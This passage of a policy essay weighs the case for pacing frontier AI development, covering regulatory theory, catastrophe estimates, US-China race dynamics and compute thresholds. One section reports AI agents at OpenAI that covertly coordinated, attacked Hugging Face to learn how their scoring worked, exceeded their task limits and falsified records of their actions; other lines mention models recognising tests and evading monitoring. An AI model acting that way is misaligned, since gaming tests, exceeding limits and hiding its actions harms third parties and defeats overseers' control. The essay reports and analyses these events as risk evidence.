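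The second theorem shows that, of the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace, provided the technology can expand only in separate steps. Some taxes offer the same guarantee at first, but once the company has acted, the regulator would do better by changing them. A company that expects this may behave differently from the start.

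The theorems need strong assumptions. They assume that the regulator starts with a sensible estimate of the danger, observes how far the company has gone and enforces the cap perfectly. They also assume that there is only one company, so no rival can overtake it, and that the technology is either good at every scale or bad at every scale, whereas AI could be useful up to a point and disastrous beyond it.

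The theorems also address the form of the limit, not how strict it should be. A regulator who thought AI was almost certainly safe would set a cap so high that it hardly slowed anyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the results still hold if safety work can make a dangerous technology safe over time, a possibility that makes waiting more valuable. A fixed 60-day wait is not an adaptive limit, because it stays the same whatever people learn. Amodei's version is closer to one, since an agency could extend the wait when a model looked dangerous.

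### Growth, learning and the case for speed

Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk to humanity's existence people should accept in return for faster economic growth from AI. His answer depends on how quickly extra income stops making people's lives better. He finds that people should accept more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives. Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on reducing the risk.

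Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) argue that firms should adopt a technology gradually while society is still learning about its harms. If a technology can do more damage as it becomes more productive, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) make the best economic argument for speed. They separate risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with progress. Going faster shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage and makes society richer sooner, so people are willing to spend more on safety. The argument works well for dangers that more wealth and less time at each stage can reduce, but less well if safety research needs months that a fast schedule doesn't leave.

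### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. About 700 joined the attack.

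OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR checked contained small falsifications.

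Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says any other removal important to the conclusions is disclosed there.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was small. Amodei argues that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

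These are predictions, and the agents appear to have been seeking a better test score rather than power over people. But they cooperated on a large scale, ignored the limits of their task and tried to hide what they had done. This behavior would be far more dangerous in a stronger system.

The attack is weaker evidence for a waiting period than it may seem, because it happened during a safety-relevant test, which companies would still run while they waited. It supports a slower pace mainly because researchers can now study the failure before anyone builds much stronger models.

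### Estimates from 5% to 75%

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. The last column gives the share of each risk that a year's delay would have to remove to save as many lives as it loses, assuming AI would prevent half of all deaths and the catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Source, as cited by Gan | Chance of catastrophe | Share a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, typical answers in surveys | 5–10% | 4–8% |
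| Samotsvety, a forecasting group, 2022 | 25% by 2100 | 1.5% |
| AI Futures Project, example at full speed | 75% | 0.5% |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI with the wrong goals takes over by 2100, while the 75% covers an 18-month burst of progress. A takeover might also leave many people alive. The researchers' answers are partly out of date. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 of them gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many experts now expect such AI within a decade, which would leave less time to make it safe than the respondents probably expected.

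Sceptics give two main reasons for a low estimate. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) doubts that AI can improve itself explosively, because good ideas get harder to find and one slow part of the research can hold up the rest. Others expect that the obstacles that could delay AI's medical benefits would also slow its other effects, giving governments time to notice problems and respond.

Both arguments have some force, but recent events have weakened them. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next models. The slow spread of new technology also offers less protection against software than against new weapons or factories; the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, needed only a network connection.

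The estimates from Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project both leave out deaths from war or from people misusing AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race could push countries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rivals might also misjudge each other's strength, because AI is harder to count than missiles. A slower pace could prevent some of these deaths, but only if rival countries all slow down. A country that slowed alone might fear being overtaken, which is also dangerous.

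### How much can researchers learn in a year?

Since even a 5% risk is far above the break-even level, the case for delay depends mostly on how much safety research can achieve. Amodei believes this research is now far more productive than in 2023. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". The July attack supports his view of today's models, since the models of 2023 couldn't have organised anything like it. But studying these models may reveal problems without solving them, and Amodei gives no figure for how much a year of research would reduce the risk.

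Lifland expects that making the risks very small will take many years, which is a reason to want a longer delay. But a single year could also help, and in the AI Futures Project's own example, a cap on risk still prevents almost half of the catastrophes.

Gan's formula for a pause gives a rough idea of how productive the research has to be. Suppose the risk at full speed is only 5%, and a company pauses for a year at the start while continuing its usual safety research. If the research is as productive as Gan assumes, the risk falls by about three percentage points, to about 1.9%. That is eight times the reduction required to offset a year's delay if AI would prevent half of all deaths. If the research is only a tenth as productive, the risk falls to about 4.6%, and the pause roughly breaks even.

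## Would pacing AI have the side effects seen in the older cases?

Pacing would probably cause several of the same side effects, though some would be mild if the limits were short. A long American slowdown could use up the country's lead over China, which is only a few months. Limits based on training compute would not cover many of the strongest models. A switch to more dangerous substitutes, which did so much harm after the OxyContin change, looks like a smaller problem because most proposals keep today's models on sale.

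### Would China overtake?

When China restricted all fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, production largely moved to Mexico. AI research wouldn't have to move, because Chinese companies already do the same work. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead by about four to eight months. If they stopped completely, it thinks China would take about a year to catch up.

Chinese companies would take longer to catch up than the length of the American lead, because they learn from American companies. They train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, and they use algorithms that Americans discovered. If the estimates are right, Chinese companies with nothing new to copy would progress at one-third to two-thirds of their present speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and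 colleagues, 2025) says a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months.

These figures indicate roughly how long the United States could delay without losing its lead. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by about four months. That is the whole lead at the low end of the range and half of it at the high end, although the lead would shrink by less than four months because Chinese progress would slow too. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about five weeks. A complete halt lasting a year would probably use up the lead.

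Test scores are a poor guide to the size of America's lead over China. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, found that Chinese models scored 9% below American ones in May 2026 and 6% below in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A single new model can account for a one-third drop in one month, and scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy.

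The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that such leads disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules. He cites an earlier fall in the gap, from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The later figures suggest that a gap can reopen, though they may come from different tests. If leads are brief, a country that slows down gives up less, but a rival can overtake it sooner.

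The AI Futures Project has several replies to the worry about China. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer methods to steal. American companies also can't yet keep out hackers working for a foreign government, so if they raced to a very powerful model, China might steal it soon afterwards. Time spent on security could even increase the American lead. If China did come close, the United States could speed up again.

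The point about theft is the most convincing, because a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the result. Speeding up again is a weaker safeguard because it works only if Americans notice in time that China is catching up, and it would mean rushing through the stage when AI is most dangerous. Americans would also have many companies to watch. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

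### China's reaction and the chip controls

Amodei's September essay asked the US government to slow AI and stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)). A foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global efforts to govern AI.

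Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, since the plan would slow both countries but deliberately keep China behind. They may still take the danger seriously. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on managing AI's security risks.

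Later that month the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone builds AI. The day after the White House announced the agreement, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). John Strand, a security specialist quoted by Collins (2026) in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, expects limits adopted by single companies or countries to be very hard to sustain until both governments and the main AI companies negotiate together.

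The effect of the existing chip controls is uncertain. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and mentions both the controls and a crackdown on distillation. But the narrowing gap in test scores suggests the opposite. Bloomberg Intelligence says that Chinese companies use leaner methods than American ones, which rely on plentiful chips. Chip scarcity may have encouraged those methods, much as Prohibition favoured spirits over beer.

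If the controls keep China well behind, they give American companies more time to slow down safely. But the controls also make it harder to persuade China to slow down too. A short American slowdown could rely on the controls, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

### When does it pay to slow down alone?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a country doesn't always lose by slowing down while its rival races. In the paper's model, two countries compete to build superintelligence, with one of them ahead. Each can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its work as safe as possible. Pausing slows a country down, but if it is far enough ahead it may still finish first. The winner gains power over the loser, while a catastrophe ruins both.

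An invented example shows why the size of the lead matters. Suppose the rival races no matter what the leader does, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced.

| | Large lead | Nearly level |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of finishing first if it races | 90% | 50% |
| Leader's chance of finishing first if it is careful | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the leader races | 15% | 15% |
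| Chance of catastrophe if the leader is careful | 4.5% | 12% |
| How bad a catastrophe must be for care to pay (value of a safe win = 1) | 0.6 | 7.5 |

A country with a large lead should be careful even if a catastrophe would be only 0.6 times as bad as winning would be good. When the countries are nearly level, a country should be careful only if a catastrophe would be at least 7.5 times as bad, because it would probably lose to one that takes the risk anyway. In this kind of model a large lead is a reason to slow down, whereas Trump gave America's lead as a reason not to.

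Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. Both countries pause if they both fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, the leader may pause while the other country races to overtake it, or both may be willing to pause, but only if they trust each other. Pausing is more attractive when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or when there is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

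Katja Grace made a similar argument without the mathematics in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). If the winner of an AI race is likely to die too, a country can be better off not racing, even if its rival does.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 15% risk. If racing carried a 1% risk in the invented example, a catastrophe would have to be about 27 times as bad as winning is good, even with the large lead. The conclusion also depends on the danger leaders believe in rather than the real one, and Trump compares the fears about AI to a hoax. Roussel and colleagues accept that there is currently little room for a pause that both countries would choose out of self-interest, though they think that room is growing as more people worry about AI. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

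### Would users switch to open-weight models?

Many OxyContin users moved to heroin because the pill they wanted had disappeared. Under most pacing proposals, customers would keep the models they already have, so few would have a reason to switch at first. They would have more reason later if American models improved slowly while open-weight models caught up.

Some open-weight developers are already close. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, topped a world ranking for autonomous coding. Moonshot, another Chinese company, then released a strong model in its Kimi series. Both companies publish model weights. The 6% gap in June was between Chinese and American models, not open-weight and closed ones, so it is only a rough guide to how much a customer would give up by switching.

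Chinese models are also often cheaper, and some customers will choose them with or without pacing, so only the extra switching that pacing causes would be a side effect. In most of these customers' hands, an open-weight model is no more dangerous than the one they left. The danger comes from the few who want to do harm, because they can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't block them or recall the copies.

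Researchers are a bigger concern for pacing, since its main aim is to limit how AI helps build better AI. A company waiting to use its own new model could do research with a foreign open-weight model instead. Foreign models are far enough behind today that the company would gain little over using its own previous model, but the loophole would become more useful if they pulled ahead. Lawmakers could close it by banning AI research with any model above a set capability score, which the AI Futures Project mentions as an alternative to its nine-month lag.

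### Measuring the wrong thing

When the federal government judged states by how many drivers broke the 55 mph limit, police concentrated on rural interstates, which had only 9% of the deaths. AI laws may have a similar problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify frontier models partly by the compute used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs (arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers).

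In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train any single model.

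His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, ten times lower. The lower threshold would help for a while, but if algorithms keep improving, lawmakers would have to keep lowering it, and it would cover more and more ordinary models.

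OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, based on pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Stronger models tend to have a lower loss. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They can measure the loss early, before the training that teaches a model to act on its own.

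That later training, called reinforcement learning, rewards a model for good results on tasks. It can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, shows this with figures for OpenAI's older models. The capability score combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
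| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Companies could also make their loss look worse than it is at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To get a worse capability score, they would have to sell a worse product or cheat in ways an auditor could probably detect.

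Kaplan's other worry is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways nobody intended. Anthropic ran an automated check for bad behaviour on four recent models. The one with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 and the one with the strongest scored 2.67, where lower is better. This evidence is only preliminary, because the model with the strongest pretraining was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining will do more of their reasoning where people can't read it.

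Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI and would be subject to any common limit, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss. He recommends keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to cheat than any single number, but harder to write into law.

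Compute limits are even more important for a worldwide pause. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and monitoring those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Their plan would also restrict research on better algorithms, because models trained with the same compute get more capable every year. They admit that the plan would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

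Anthropic's figures make such a pause look harder to enforce. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls them bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. According to one reply, secret projects would also be easier, so a pause couldn't last as long. In another reply, a commenter points out that Anthropic said "most" of its models, and guesses that the largest still needed more than 10²⁶. If so, inspectors could still find the biggest projects by looking for large numbers of chips, at least for now.

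### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Rent control tends to help people who already have homes and hurt those still looking for one. David Sacks, the investor and former Trump adviser, thinks Anthropic's proposals would similarly favor large AI companies. In October he warned that the company's draft safety bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He has also said that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

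Anthropic's figures weaken the second point, since many of its leading models used less than a tenth of the compute that Sacks considers typical. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains its models more efficiently. But Sacks is right that audits burden small companies more. If audits and evaluators cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget and 10% of a $100 million one.

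Unlike an audit, a waiting period would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models. A smaller company could keep improving its models until they were strong enough to fall under the rule, which should narrow the gap. The leaders would benefit if every company had to wait, including those far behind, or if the law let the leaders agree among themselves how fast to go. There is no direct evidence yet on how waiting periods affect competition. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of favoring the leaders by setting the threshold by capability and paying for small companies' audits.

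### Catching up after a pause

After Prohibition ended, Americans took about a decade to return to their old level of drinking. AI companies would probably catch up much faster after a pause. They could keep buying chips during the pause and use them all for research as soon as it ended. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder", because it could make progress dangerously fast if an agreement collapsed.

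Requiring companies to use their chips for customers would keep the chips busy, but companies could still switch them back to research later. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining would also give companies time to find better ways to train models. A pause could therefore postpone the danger and then compress it into a shorter period.

This matters less for short delays. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it grows by about a quarter in two months and fourfold in a year. For long international pauses, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A simpler precaution would be to end the pause gradually by raising a cap on research compute in steps.

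### Stronger models inside the companies

Outsiders know little about what AI companies do with their unreleased models, just as nobody kept sales figures for illegal alcohol under Prohibition. Kaplan's article disclosed three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic's staff already use the November model, which scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Fable 5.2.

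A law that restricted only public releases would make this worse, because companies could keep using their best models privately to build better ones. Amodei's waiting period covers that private use, but someone has to check that companies comply. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside view of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers.

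This reason is hard to reject if slowing down alone is safer when rivals have less to copy. But accepting it means the public must trust the evaluators. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic accepts that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies and proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Such figures would reveal few technical secrets, but outsiders would still need evaluators to confirm them.

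### Where the comparisons break down

Road deaths happen every year, so states can compare the results of different speed limits and keep a lower limit if a higher one kills too many people elsewhere. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to change the rule. The AI Futures Project therefore wants assessors to estimate the danger in advance rather than count failures afterwards.

Years without a catastrophe wouldn't prove much either. It would take about 300 of them to show with 95% confidence that a steady risk was below 1% a year. Researchers can learn how AI systems fail from smaller accidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but not how often a much stronger system would kill people. If governments slowed AI and nothing terrible happened, supporters would credit the slowdown and opponents would say there had never been much danger. Researchers couldn't settle the dispute,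 because they couldn't observe what would have happened without the slowdown.

AI also differs from most older technologies because it can help make itself safe. Slowing its development could therefore deprive safety researchers of useful AI help, whereas slowing traffic doesn't stop engineers from designing safer roads. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late, when researchers have smarter AI to help them. It criticises its own proposal to fix compute shares because most of the extra time would come earlier. But a model with the wrong goals could sabotage safety research, so researchers can rely on its help only as far as they can check its work. An exemption for safety research would let them use new models during a waiting period, if inspectors could stop companies from abusing the exemption.

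The answer also depends on which older cases are chosen. Critics of regulation often cite nuclear power and self-driving cars, where delay can lead to deaths, while supporters prefer to cite thalidomide. Researchers tend to study laws that changed suddenly and left good records, and these laws may not be typical of rules that slow a technology.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that we underestimate how often people have held back technologies, because abandoned technologies leave few traces. Grace's essay lists many examples, including human cloning, geoengineering and some medical research. Maas and Grace are both concerned about the dangers of AI, but their examples are good evidence against the claim that nobody can slow a technology down.

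Grace's examples are much weaker evidence that slowing a technology saves lives. One is a vaccine against strep A bacteria. She writes that American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Some of the other technologies were easy to give up. The physicist Leo Szilard warned in 1950 that a cobalt bomb might make the Earth uninhabitable. No country is known to have built one, but a weapon that would also kill its owner has little military use. Companies and governments expect far more from AI, so they will find it harder to hold back.
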